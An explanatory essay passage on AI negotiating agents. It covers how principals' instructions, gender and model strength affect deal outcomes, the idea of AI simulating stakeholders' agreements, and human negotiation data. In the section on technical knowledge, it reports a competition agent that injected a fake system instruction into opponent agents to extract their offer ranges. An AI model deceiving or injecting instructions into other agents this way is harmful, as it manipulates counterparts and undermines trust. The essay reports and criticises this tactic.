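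About 35% of human deals split the surplus equally, compared with roughly 14% of agent deals. A person may settle on an even split because it seems fair, but an agent's playbook might not include fairness.

### How much gender explains

Imas and colleagues report that the participants' measured characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation in results. These included gender, other demographics, the Big Five personality traits, attitudes to risk, and negotiating experience. Embeddings of the playbooks' text explained 63%. An embedding can have more dimensions than there were participants, so the 63% figure is convincing only if the researchers tested the model on playbooks they had not used to fit it.

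Gender alone can explain at most 16.9% of the variation and probably explains much less, but even a small share could matter. If gender explained 1%, the gap between women and men would be about 0.2 standard deviations, or $200 a car if the standard deviation were $1,000.

According to eLLMo, women selling the car did worse than men when people bargained in person, but, surprisingly, women's seller agents did better than men's when agents bargained. The paper's abstract confirms that some demographic effects reversed, but eLLMo gives no size or margin of error for either gap.

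The number of negotiations makes this comparison look more precise than it is, because each author's gender counts only once, however many opponents the agent meets. If half the participants were women, the agent arm had about 150 authors of each gender, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.32 standard deviations. The human arm had about 76 sellers of each gender, enough for the same chance of detecting a gap of about 0.45 standard deviations. The reversal should therefore be replicated before anyone relies on it.

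### How an author's gender can reach the agent

The agents shared a model, a template and the facts about the car, so an author's gender could have affected them only through the wording of the playbooks. If the reversal isn't a chance result, women and men must have written their playbooks differently.

The men and women may have chosen different strategies. A woman who would hesitate to refuse $19,500 in person can write the refusal into a playbook and not have to watch the buyer's reaction. If that discomfort affects women more than men, delegating would help women more. Practice runs could also produce differences, because someone who tests ten drafts will probably submit a better playbook than someone who tests one.

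The strategies may also have been the same, with the model responding only to how they were written. A playbook's tone or vocabulary can implicitly signal its author's gender, and the model might play the seller differently because of it. To check, a researcher could reduce each playbook to its prices and rules, then rewrite them all in the same style. If a gap remained after the rewriting, it would come from strategy.

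In the MIT and Stanford working paper on investment advice, women received more cautious recommendations because of what they wrote. In the car negotiations, what women wrote seems to have helped them as sellers.

### Machine fluency

Imas and colleagues use "machine fluency" to mean the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's own objective. Suppose two people want the highest price for the Camry. One writes, "Get the best deal you can." The other writes, "Open at $21,800, come down by at most $200 a round, and in the last round accept anything above $18,000." The second instruction leaves less to interpretation, whereas the model may take the first as a request to be agreeable or to finish quickly.

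Detailed instructions can also do harm. If the second seller had written "never accept less than $19,000", her agent would refuse a final offer of $18,500 and earn nothing instead of $500. Fluency in this sense means anticipating such cases.

Economists who study delegation usually worry that an agent will make too little effort, and they design pay to prevent it. A language model has no pay to lose, so the related risk, which the researchers call "specification hazard", is that it works hard at something its principal didn't mean.

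eLLMo treats machine fluency as everything that the measured characteristics leave unexplained, and describes it as largely unrelated to familiar traits. The paper's abstract disagrees, since it reports that people's individual types predict their fluency. If that is right, the skill could become a new source of inequality between groups, even among people who use the same model.

However, a low surplus may come from a bad strategy rather than poor fluency in expressing a good one. Comparing each person's results when bargaining face to face and through an agent would help separate the two causes, though discomfort with live bargaining would still complicate the comparison.

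### A principal's own words and an assigned persona

eLLMo presents the car experiment as the foundation for its product, which gives simulated buyers detailed personas. The conclusion doesn't follow. The playbooks told agents how to bargain, without describing the people who wrote them. Their influence shows that instructions matter, but it doesn't show that a model told to be a cautious 40-year-old woman will bargain as such women do.

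A model assigned a persona behaves in ways it associates with that label. In the simulated ultimatum game, "Ms." changed how often a responder accepted $2, although no woman had stated the minimum she would accept. A woman's playbook for her agent contains her own choices. The label and the playbook can have opposite effects, and a commercial agent may receive both, because an app can add the user's name or profile to her instructions.

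For example, suppose agents using women's playbooks sell the car for $150 more than agents using men's, but telling an agent that its principal is a woman lowers the price by $100. If the app adds a woman's gender to her playbook, her advantage over a man falls from $150 to $50. An experimenter could measure both effects by running every playbook three times, with the principal labelled a woman, labelled a man, and not labelled at all.

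The remedies also differ. If a woman's instructions to her agent lose her money, she can revise them, and practice runs may show her where they fail. If the cause is the model's associations with women, the developer would have to correct those or keep her gender out of the prompt, because she can't change them herself.

### Project Deal and the stronger model

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) seems to contradict the car experiment. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office let Claude agents trade their belongings. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers shaped each agent's system prompt, and nobody could intervene once trading began.

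Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real, and people exchanged the goods agreed in its 186 deals, which were worth just over $4,000 in total.

People completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same broken folding bike, with the same seller and buyer, sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. The random assignment makes Opus's advantage credible, although a company that sells the stronger model has an interest in this result.

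Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the chance of selling an item or on the price a buyer paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the $6 difference was no longer significant. The agents weren't ignoring instructions about style, since one bargained as a despondent cowboy at its principal's request.

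Anthropic acknowledges that this is "somewhat in tension" with the results of Imas and colleagues. Anthropic did not report results by gender, so the two studies conflict only on whether a principal's instructions matter.

### Why the two experiments can disagree

| | Car experiment | Project Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the prompt | Playbook in the participant's own words | Interview with Claude |
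| Participant's goal | Largest possible surplus | Chosen by each participant |
| Goods | One car with fixed reservation values | Over 500 items of different value |
| Measure of instructions | Author's identity and full text | Aggressive or not |
| Models | The same for everyone | Opus or Haiku at random in two runs |

Anthropic's conclusion depends on treating the asking price as separate from the instructions. But telling an agent to ask $60 instead of $40 is an instruction, and perhaps the most important one a seller gives. In the car experiment, an opening price would count as part of the playbook. Some of the aggressive sellers may have owned better things, so the $6 doesn't prove that high asking prices earned sellers more, but it does mean Project Deal mainly tested the effect of tone.

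The test of tone was also imprecise. Claude read the interviews and classified each person as aggressive or not. The blogger dgallitelli puts the aggressive share at about 41%, or 28 of the 69 people. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more per item, with a p-value of 0.778, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −$3.30 to $4.50. That interval includes a saving of $2.45, as large as the benefit of having Opus, so the experiment can't show that instructions matter less than the model.

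The design made the effect of the model easier to detect than the effect of people's instructions. Anthropic could compare the same item, or the same person, under Opus and Haiku. But each person's instructions stayed the same in all four runs, so Anthropic could assess the instructions only by comparing different people with different belongings. The interview may also have reduced the differences in how people expressed themselves, since everyone answered Claude's questions instead of writing and testing a playbook. And some people weren't trying to get the best price; one wanted colleagues to see him as "nice and not a haggler".

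Imas and colleagues report that better models made "not much of a difference". This may be consistent with Project Deal's results if Imas and colleagues upgraded both sides. Anthropic estimates that switching the seller from Haiku to Opus raises the price by $2.68 and that the same switch for the buyer lowers it by $2.45, so upgrading both raises it by only 23 cents. The choice of model matters most when one side has a weaker model than the other. Stanford HAI describes another experiment in which weaker seller agents lost up to 14% of their profit compared with negotiations between equally matched agents.

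If this explanation is right, instructions will matter most in markets where everyone has similarly capable models. Where some people can afford only a weak model, they could lose more because of the model than because of their instructions.

Either disadvantage could be hard to notice. In Project Deal, people rated deals made by Opus and by Haiku as about equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is neutral. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Someone with a poor playbook would probably be no better at recognising how much it had worsened her deals.

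### What a warm style costs

People often expect women to bargain more warmly than men. If women also write warmer instructions, their agents might get worse deals. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of warmth in a competition between agents instructed by 253 participants. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini and bargained over the price of a chair and over rental and job contracts with several terms. The preprint covers about 120,000 negotiations, and the version published in PNAS in 2026 covers more than 180,000.

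A second model, GPT-4.5, scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness, sympathy and an understanding of the other side's needs. The researchers then estimated the effects of warmth and dominance together:

result = constant + b₁ × warmth + b₂ × dominance + remainder.

The coefficient b₁ compares agents that differ in warmth but are equally dominant. This matters because an agent can sound friendly and still insist on a high price.

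Warm agents reached more deals and left the other side more satisfied. In the negotiations with several terms, they also earned more points overall. In completed deals, however, warm agents claimed less value and dominant agents claimed more. Whether a warm agent earns less money overall therefore depends on how often a colder agent would fail to reach a deal.

In an invented case with the $4,000 car, a cold agent reaches a deal in 80% of its negotiations and makes $2,200 per deal, which averages $1,760 per negotiation. A warm agent reaches a deal in 95% and makes $2,000 per deal, which averages $1,900. If the cold agent also reached a deal in 95%, it would average $2,090, and warmth would cost $190 per negotiation. A seller with many interested buyers might accept the higher risk of failure, but a job candidate with one offer probably shouldn't.

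MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two agents at the extremes. "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness, and other agents often walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport and then use what it learned to get "every drop of value", and it reached deals and did well in them.

"Therapist 2.0" also helps explain why warmth did better here than cooperation in the experiment by Jeon and colleagues, where cooperative sellers got only 19% of the surplus. A prompt that asks for cooperation may lead a model to concede on price, whereas a warm agent can be considerate without lowering its demands. Someone who wants a friendly agent should therefore also tell it when to hold firm.

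Technical knowledge also helped. The agent that won the competition had to work through its objectives and walk-away point before each negotiation. Another agent, which did especially well at claiming value, sent its opponents a fake system instruction to list their offers from opening to final and assured them that it would not see the answers. Both techniques are forms of machine fluency that have little to do with warmth, and the second is deceptive. If men and women differ in their experience with language models, such techniques could create a gender gap even among people with the same bargaining style.

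Vaccaro and colleagues scored the warmth of prompts, not of the people who wrote them, so the results don't show that women wrote warmer prompts. If women did write warmer prompts in the car experiment, that might help explain why their seller agents did better. The agents' results in that experiment included a cluster at zero surplus, and some of those zeros may have been failed negotiations. Warmer sellers could have lost fewer deals and so earned more on average, even at slightly lower prices. To test this explanation, researchers could compare how often women's and men's agents reached a deal, and then compare the prices in completed deals.

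## Simulated stakeholders and the agreements reached for them

In the car experiment, people wrote their agents' instructions. Some researchers want AI systems to reach and act on agreements for people who have given no instructions. The model then has to come up with each person's demands, so whatever it associates with that person's gender, age or income can affect the terms.

### Moving a table without talking

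Two people who have to carry a table across a room usually know who should take which end without discussing it. Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues (2014), in *Unwritten rules*, explain this by virtual bargaining, in which each person imagines the deal they would reach if they talked and then does their part of it. This works only if the deal is obvious to both and each knows that it is obvious to the other.

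The simplest example is the Hi–Lo game. Two players separately choose "Hi" or "Lo". They get $10 each if both choose Hi, $1 each if both choose Lo, and nothing if their choices differ. People choose Hi, but it is hard to explain why. A player who tries to predict the other's choice has to imagine the other predicting hers, and so on without end. Game theory's standard tool, the Nash equilibrium, is a pair of choices from which neither player would gain by switching alone. It doesn't explain why people choose Hi, because both choosing Lo is an equilibrium too. Misyak and Chater (2014), in *Virtual bargaining*, argue that the concept is sometimes too broad and sometimes misses good solutions. On their theory, players choose Hi without talking because they would agree on it at once if they could talk.

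When the players' interests conflict, the theory needs a rule for choosing among possible deals. Misyak and colleagues suggest the Nash bargaining solution, which starts from what each side gets without a deal and maximizes the product of the two gains. For the marketing manager, whose reservation value is $100,000 and whose employer would pay up to $140,000, the rule picks the salary P that maximizes

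(P − 100,000) × (140,000 − P).

The answer is $120,000, halfway between the limits.

Unequal power changes what people agree to. If a despot and a servant both stand near the same end of a table, the servant walks to the far end without being told, because both know what the despot would insist on. This is a realistic description of behaviour, but an AI system that used the same reasoning to decide what to do would reproduce the inequality. Whether anyone should be bound by such an agreement is a separate question.

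The theory also depends on what both people know. Suppose the end nearest the despot is sticky with fresh paint and only the servant has noticed. The imagined deal still gives the despot that end, since she would not know to object. Similarly, if a job candidate has a second offer that isn't in the model's input, the agreement the model simulates for her will leave it out.

### A proposal for AI systems

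*When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues) treats virtual bargaining as a method of moral judgment. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes it for AI systems. Contractualism is the view that people with conflicting aims should do what they would agree to under suitable conditions. "Resource-rational" means that the system puts effort into finding that agreement only when doing so is worthwhile. It can follow an existing rule, which takes little computation, or simulate a negotiation, which takes more. For new situations that affect many people, it may have to involve the people themselves.

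One of their examples is a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. All the neighbours are invited to a New Year's Eve party and consent to it. A system that knew this and understood the ban's purpose could justify an exception.

In one version of the proposal, the value of an arrangement x is the product of everyone's gains from it, as in the salary example but with N people:

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x).

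Each Δu is what a person gains compared with not cooperating. The system chooses the method m that maximizes the expected product minus the cost C of using that method:

E[Δu₁(x_m) × … × Δu_N(x_m) − C(m, x_m)].

Levine and colleagues tested the idea on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when the collaborator who owns it can't be reached. In the 120 hard cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. Models told to apply rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right on both, but generated the most text. Models allowed to choose between the two methods first had results in between.

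The researchers wrote the cases and the correct answers, defining the correct answer as the one a virtual bargain would give. The near-perfect scores therefore show that models can apply the method to cases written for it, but not that they can tell what a particular stranger wants.

In its fullest form, the simulation would include each person's own interests and values. Levine and colleagues also allow simpler versions that use "reasonable priors" for facts that are unknown or unimportant, and a demographic persona could influence those priors. A model that knows only that someone is a 45-year-old Hispanic woman might base its priors on her group, which would be statistical discrimination. The reservation value is often unknown, and it always matters because every gain in the formula is measured from it.

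One safeguard they describe is to have a separate AI represent each stakeholder and let a human committee accept or reject the result. This would help only if the committee could recognise a wrong demand. Their experiment did not vary anyone's gender, ethnicity or status.

### How an error in a demand reaches the settlement

Let r be a worker's reservation value, R the employer's, and b the worker's bargaining power, from 0 to 1. She receives

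r + b(R − r) = (1 − b)r + bR.

The Nash bargaining solution is the case b = 0.5. If the simulation sets r one dollar too low, the surplus looks one dollar larger and she gets back a fraction b of that dollar, so her settlement falls by 1 − b dollars.

Suppose the marketing manager would refuse anything below $100,000, but the model's estimate of this reservation value is $94,000. The $6,000 error is close to the $5,820 average gap in salary targets that Born and colleagues found, though a target is not a reservation value and the two may change differently.

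| | b = 0.5 | b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement with the true r of $100,000 | $120,000 | $110,000 |
| Settlement with a simulated r of $94,000 | $117,000 | $105,500 |
| Loss | $3,000 | $4,500 |
| Loss as a share of her gain from the deal | 15% | 45% |
| Error that would wipe out her whole gain | $40,000 | $13,333 |

The weaker worker, who had less to begin with, loses more from the same error. If the model understated her reservation value by more than $13,333, it would show her agreeing to a salary she would turn down.

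An error can also help the worker. In the ultimatum game, the simulated women held out for more than the simulated men. If the model overstates a worker's reservation value, r, by $6,000, she gains the amount the table shows her losing, at the employer's expense. If the model put r above $140,000, it would wrongly conclude that no deal was possible.

A persona might also change b. With a $40,000 surplus, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the worker's salary by $4,000. If the model also understates r by $6,000, her salary drops to $112,400, a loss of $7,600. That is $600 more than the two errors would take from her separately, because the lower b applies to a surplus that is now overstated by $6,000.

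A party loses more from an understated reservation value when the group is larger. If N parties with equal power divide a sum of money, a party loses all but 1/N of the amount by which its reservation value is understated. In a group of eight, it loses 87.5 cents for every dollar of understatement, and the other seven share that money.

The formula that Levine and colleagues propose for choosing a method might not lead the system to check with the worker. At $120,000, the worker and the employer each gain $20,000, and the product of their gains is 400 million. At $117,000, they gain $17,000 and $23,000, and the product is 391 million. The worker loses 15% of her gain, but the product falls by only 2.25% because it changes little near its maximum. If the system weighed this small difference against the effort of contacting her, it could decide not to contact her.

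### Who attends the transit meeting

Public meetings about bus and rail routes tend to attract older, richer residents who own cars. Planners can't rerun a hearing with different people in the room, but Cho and Wu (2026) simulated this in *AGORA*. They created 64 personas, each with an income, age, disability status, way of commuting, home area and set of weighted priorities. They then drew groups of eight personas for the meetings, using eight different mixes. One mix drew more heavily on affluent seniors, for example, and another on residents who depend on transit.

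In each meeting, a planning agent proposed a set of 12 routes. The personas, all played by GPT-4.1-mini, criticised the plan and voted on it with a number from 0 to 1. The planner then revised the plan, and the process repeated for up to eight rounds. Half of the meetings also had acceptance rules, which required an average vote of at least 0.55 and limited the share of unserved travel and the differences between groups. Cho and Wu ran every mix ten times on each of two standard test networks, one with 15 nodes and one with 30.

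The mix of attendees had no statistically significant effect on passengers' costs, the operator's costs or the quality of service. On the smaller network without acceptance rules, the median passenger cost was only 5% higher with the most expensive mix than with the cheapest. Representative meetings tended to do slightly better for the worst-off passengers on that network, but this could also be due to chance. On the larger network, most plans failed the acceptance rules.

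Holding a discussion mattered much more than who took part. On the smaller network, every meeting started from the same published plan, in which 98.9% of travel needed no transfer. After discussions without acceptance rules, the median share of travel needing no transfer was between 72% and 78%, and the operator's costs fell by more than half. Direct travel was lowest, and unserved travel highest, in meetings dominated by residents who depend on transit.

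People who rely on buses would presumably defend direct service. The differences between mixes were small enough to be noise, but the decline from the starting plan was not small. The planner's revisions may have favoured lower operating costs regardless of what the personas wanted, or the personas may not have pressed for what bus-reliant residents need. Cho and Wu have no human meetings to compare with, and they present AGORA as a controlled sensitivity analysis, not a replica of public meetings.

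AGORA uses demographic personas, but it isn't a paired audit. The personas also came with preference weights, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a label such as "low income". The personas voted on plans without setting a reservation value, and ten runs per mix could easily miss a moderate effect. The null result concerns who attends a simulated meeting, so it is weak evidence about whether the model states each attendee's demands correctly.

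This matters for Cho and Wu's suggestion that agencies unable to get balanced attendance could add a representative synthetic population as a safeguard. Simulated bus riders would stand in for the real riders who did not attend.

Simulated stakeholders could misrepresent disagreements among real residents, such as those recorded in *Negotiative Alignment* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025). The study involved 35 people in Montreal, including wheelchair users, seniors and LGBTQIA2+ residents. Twelve of them rated 20 streets from 1 to 4. On one street, Rue Commune, wheelchair users gave accessibility a 1 and some LGBTQIA2+ participants gave it a 4, so an average of 2.5 would describe neither experience. Discussion resolved some factual disagreements, such as whether a ramp existed, but disagreements that reflected different needs remained.

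A model could probably guess that cobblestones are a problem for a wheelchair user. It is less likely to know about a particular ramp, and participants who knew such ramps rated them more favourably. Mushkani and colleagues had only two people in each group for the street ratings, so the ratings can't serve as a standard for what wheelchair users in general would demand. They also tested no simulated residents, so their evidence is only indirect.

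### Varied negotiations with the same ending

*Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) shows that a simulation can look more convincing than it should because its parties say different things. Five agents, representing a public authority and four interest groups, negotiated over limits on bank trading or over who should lose power in an electricity emergency. The agents had mandates but no gender, ethnicity or age. On each of up to 15 turns, one agent supported, opposed, conceded, made a counterproposal or left, and gave a short reason. The authority would decide anything still open at the end.

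Without a structured notebook, 314 of 315 negotiations ended with no agreement. Switching on the models' reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering, didn't help. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 made only counterproposals in all 45 of its negotiations.

DeepSeek V3.2 is the more worrying case. In the electricity scenario with reasoning on, all 15 runs ended without agreement, even though its agents softened their positions in 93% of them and no two runs followed the same sequence of moves. Someone reading the transcripts would have seen parties exploring compromises and trading exceptions.

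The rules did not prevent agreement, since a simple program that conceded more as the deadline approached reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs. The language models also reached agreement in 141 of 180 runs when they kept a private notebook with five headings, including their own concessions, the others' concessions and the open issues. They had to write the notes themselves; when they were given a ready-made summary of who had softened their position, no run reached agreement.

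Human negotiators fall between these extremes. Andric cites research on negotiated rulemaking in the United States, where the affected parties reach full consensus in roughly a third of cases. He doesn't treat that as a direct benchmark for his invented scenarios, and he has no matched human data. But he argues that negotiations don't end the same way every time in any documented human setting. He also faults the notebook runs because nearly all of their agreements were compromises.

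Virtual bargaining depends on the outcome of the simulated negotiation. Here, whether the stakeholders "would agree" depended on a notebook that had nothing to do with their interests. Detailed personas could make the transcripts even more varied without making the outcomes more lifelike. The same problem might explain AGORA's null result, if its agents' decisions depended only weakly on the people they were playing.

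### When the stronger side gains nothing

The despot and the servant reach an unequal deal because both understand who holds the power. Language models often fail to connect power with the terms of a deal. In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), four small OpenAI models negotiated the sale of a house. The seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Human pairs in an earlier experiment with these limits typically settled at $230,000, an even split.

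The researchers then changed the two sides' bargaining positions. A strong seller had a house in high demand and no need to hurry, while a weak one had to sell in a recession. A strong buyer had several similar houses to choose from, while a weak one had no other leads. The reservation values stayed the same, so only b in the formula should have changed. The table gives median prices in thousands of dollars for prompts that also described the house.

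| Situation | Expected price | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | Higher | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | Lower | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | Lower | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | Higher | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |

GPT-4.1-nano gave the seller the whole surplus in all four situations, and GPT-4o-mini gave it all to the buyer. With o4-mini, a weak seller got $8,700 more than a strong one. Only GPT-4.1-mini's prices moved in the expected direction, and only when the buyer's position changed. Leaving out the description of the house and the prices of similar ones had a larger effect on GPT-4.1-mini, lowering its median price to $225,000 in every situation.

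These extreme prices affect how much an error in r costs each party. A seller simulated by GPT-4o-mini gets none of the surplus, so her b is 0 and the price equals her reservation value. If the model set that value $6,000 too low and settled there, she would lose the full $6,000. A seller simulated by GPT-4.1-nano has a b of 1 and would lose nothing from the same error, but the buyer could lose money if the model set the buyer's limit too high.

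Two features of the experiment weaken the comparison with people. The printed prompts gave both strong and weak buyers a target of $225,000, so a buyer who opened at that price may simply have been following instructions. And Shah and colleagues had human results only for the balanced case, so they can't show how much people would have adjusted in the others.

They didn't test demographic cues either, although the description of the weak buyer happens to include one. His wife wants a new house quickly because they recently had children. A model that conceded more in this role might be responding to his lack of other options, the urgency or his being a father. An employer's agent that reads about a candidate's family could make the same mix of inferences.

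### Conceding too easily

In Andric's negotiations the agents held out to the end, but in other games models give way too easily. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which models made cautious offers that other models usually accepted. They compared 216 people with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, in a chip-trading game. Three players each started with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth the same to everyone, but players knew only their own values for the other colours.

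In the three-colour version, the human groups obtained 59% of the largest possible gain and the GPT-4o groups 62%. People mostly proposed swapping similar numbers of chips. The models often proposed trades that gained them little or even lost them value, and some of these proposals gave away five chips for every one requested. Agents that had given up their chips early this way could not take better trades later.

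Qian and colleagues suggest that training on cooperative conversations may have made the models accommodating, but they didn't test this. The game probably also affects how much models concede. A chip trade is complete once one other player accepts it. In Andric's negotiations, at least two parties had to keep conceding until the end to reach an agreement, and a party could always make a counterproposal. A tendency to concede in one setting is therefore a poor guide to behavior in another.

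It might seem harmless if every simulated party concedes too much, since the errors would cancel. With equal power they do. Suppose the model assumes that the worker would accept $6,000 less than she really would, and that the employer would pay $6,000 more. At b = 0.5 the salary stays at $120,000. In general, if both limits are wrong by an amount e, the settlement changes by

−(1 − b)e + be = −(1 − 2b)e.

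At b = 0.25, the worker loses $3,000. Equal softness on both sides still costs the weaker party money.

The errors also stop cancelling if the model concedes more for some people than for others. If it understated a woman's reservation value by $8,000 and a man's by $6,000, and overstated the employer's limit by $6,000 in both cases, she would get $1,000 less than he would, even with equal bargaining power. The players in the chip game had no gender or ethnicity, so Qian and colleagues' results show a general tendency to concede but not whether it varies by group.

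## Whether the simulated differences match those between human negotiators

When a model simulates a woman as demanding less than a man, it misrepresents her only if similar women don't demand less in real negotiations. Checking this requires data on how people negotiate, which show a more complicated pattern than the familiar claim that women don't ask.

### What women and men ask for

*Do Women Avoid Salary Negotiations?* (Leibbrandt and List, 2015) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned nearly 2,500 job seekers to jobs with different terms. When the employer did not say that pay was negotiable, men were more likely to negotiate for higher pay, and women were more likely to signal that they would work for less. When the employer said it was, these differences disappeared and even tended to reverse.

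Later studies found that women ask at least as often as men. *Do Women Ask?* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2018) used a survey of about 4,600 Australian employees. Among people with similar jobs and hours, women had asked for a raise as often as men, but men who asked got one about 20% of the time and women about 15%. In *Now, Women Do Ask* (Kray, Kennedy and Lee, 2024), 54% of women and 44% of men who had recently graduated from a leading American business school said they had negotiated their job offers. Both studies rely on self-reports, and business graduates are probably more comfortable negotiating than most people.

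The salary audits of chatbots measure how much women ask for, which is separate from how often they ask. The best human data on amounts come from *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality* (Roussille, 2024), a study of more than 110,000 candidates on Hired.com, a recruitment site mainly for engineers. Every candidate had to post the salary they wanted. Firms saw this figure with the résumé and sent a salary bid before any interview. The site also recorded the final salaries of those hired.

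Women asked for 6.6% less than men overall, and for 2.9% ($3,830 a year) less than men with comparable résumés. Among candidates with comparable résumés, the gap was 2.2% in bids and 1.4% in final offers, so about half of the gap in requests remained in the final offers. If the same share remained when candidates followed a chatbot's advice exactly, the average gap of $5,820 that Born and colleagues found in salary targets would become about $2,800 in final salaries.

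In mid-2018, the site began filling in the salary box, which it had previously left empty, for some candidates, including all software engineers in San Francisco. It entered the median bid for people with the same job title, location and experience. Women then asked for 3.2% more, while men asked for about the same as before, and the gap in salary requests closed. The gap in bids also closed, although the site had not told firms about the change, and women received no fewer bids.

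Roussille also reports that the gap in final offers fell to zero, but the evidence for this is much weaker. It comes from 2,476 hires, and the estimated narrowing of 1.9 percentage points has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the data are compatible with no narrowing. The site also lacked the records she needed to build a control group, so she had to compare candidates before and after the change.

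Her explanation is that women had underestimated what the market paid for their skills. This fits the result well, since the same median changed women's requests but not men's.

### What they get and how others treat them

Mazei and colleagues (2015) combined 123 comparisons of women and men in negotiations, covering 10,888 people. On average, men got slightly better economic results, by about 0.20 standard deviations. The difference shrank when negotiators had experience, knew the bargaining range, or negotiated for somebody else. Women did better than men in settings where bargaining hard clashed least with what people expect of women. A language model that favoured men by 0.20 standard deviations in every setting would therefore match the human average but be wrong about many negotiations.

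These results combine what women do with how others respond to them. Ayres and Siegelman (1995) separated the two by having testers follow the same script while bargaining for new cars in the Chicago area, so differences in price had to come from the dealers. The dealers' final offers were about $1,100 higher for Black men, $410 higher for Black women and $90 higher for white women than for white men.

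Hernandez and colleagues (2019) found that evaluators with more racial bias expected Black job seekers to negotiate less than white ones. When Black job seekers negotiated anyway, these evaluators gave them lower starting salaries. Black job seekers could therefore face a penalty for asking for more that women on Hired.com did not.

Using a computer program as the other negotiator can remove that side's prejudice from the experiment. In *Using Intelligent Agents to Examine Gender in Negotiations*, Johnson, DeVault and colleagues had 440 computer science students negotiate a job offer with an automated recruiter that adapted its offers to what each student did but did not take their gender into account. Women countered its first offer 54% of the time and men 56%, and their final salaries did not differ significantly. Countering mattered far more than gender. Students who made at least one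 offer averaged $92,946, while those who accepted the first offer got $80,000.

Some students saw a job description or company reviews designed to put women off, for example by mentioning sexism at the firm. Women who saw these stated lower minimum salaries than women who saw a supportive version, though the evidence was borderline. Their final salaries were no lower. A lower minimum need not reduce the final salary if the other side doesn't know about it and the negotiator doesn't drop to it.

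Johnson and colleagues reasonably take their results as a reason to examine employers more closely, but their sample was too small to rule out a gender gap of typical size. With about 130 women and 308 men, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations, which is larger than the average gap Mazei and colleagues found.

### Direction

In the salary audits, the models recommended lower salary requests to women than to men. This matches the direction of the gap in at least one market, Hired.com, where women asked for less than men with similar résumés.

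The simulated and human differences match less closely in which terms candidates prioritize. Johnson and colleagues had students divide 11 points among salary, bonus, stock options and vacation, according to how much they valued each. Women gave stock options an average of 1.70 points, and men gave them 1.99. Models also gave equity lower priority when advising women. But women did not value vacation significantly more than men did, although earlier research had suggested they would.

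On Hired.com, showing candidates the median salary closed the gap between what men and women asked for. Roussille therefore rules out a preference for other benefits as the reason women had asked for less, since seeing the median would not have changed that preference. A model that lowered a woman's salary target because it assumed she wanted flexible hours would be wrong about these engineers.

Studies of human negotiators differ on which group is treated worst by race. The Chicago dealers gave Black men the worst offers in 1995, but Black women had fared worst in an earlier, smaller test by Ayres. In the audit by Salinas and colleagues, the models' advice was worst for people with names associated with Black women, which matches the earlier test better. Both comparisons are loose, because the testers were buying cars and the people in the prompts were selling things.

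When models choose between people, they sometimes favour women. Rozado (2026) gave 20 models pairs of candidates for 12 desirable outcomes, including a promotion, a mortgage and a university place, in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. The models chose the woman in 56.4% of nearly 24,000 decisions. The figure was 54.1% when he removed the line that stated gender, so that only the names indicated it.

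Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the genders swapped. A model that judged only the documents would pick the same one both times and so choose the woman once and the man once. Let w be the share of pairs in which the model chose the woman both times, and m the share in which it chose the man both times. The share of decisions that favour women is then

(1 + w − m) / 2.

The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time, 12.8 percentage points more often than the man. Gender probably didn't change the decision in most pairs, but when it did, it usually helped the woman. Position in the prompt mattered slightly more, as the models chose whoever came first 57.2% of the time.

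For undesirable outcomes, such as a layoff or an eviction, the models chose men about as often as women (51.3% of cases). Differences between ethnic groups were tiny or absent. Rozado tested selection rather than bargaining, so his results don't contradict the salary audits.

Another selection experiment found nearly the opposite. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) showed six small open models 332,044 Indian job advertisements and asked whether an equally qualified "Mr. X" or "Ms. X" should get an interview. Most models favoured men, especially for better-paid jobs. One chose the woman for 1.4% of jobs, while another chose her for 87.3%.

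The prompts may explain part of the disagreement. The models Rozado tested could compare two documents, whereas those in the Indian audit were given only the job and the title, which could encourage them to match the job to a stereotype. The models also differ in size and training. An audit of a single model could have reported a strong preference for women or for men, depending on the model.

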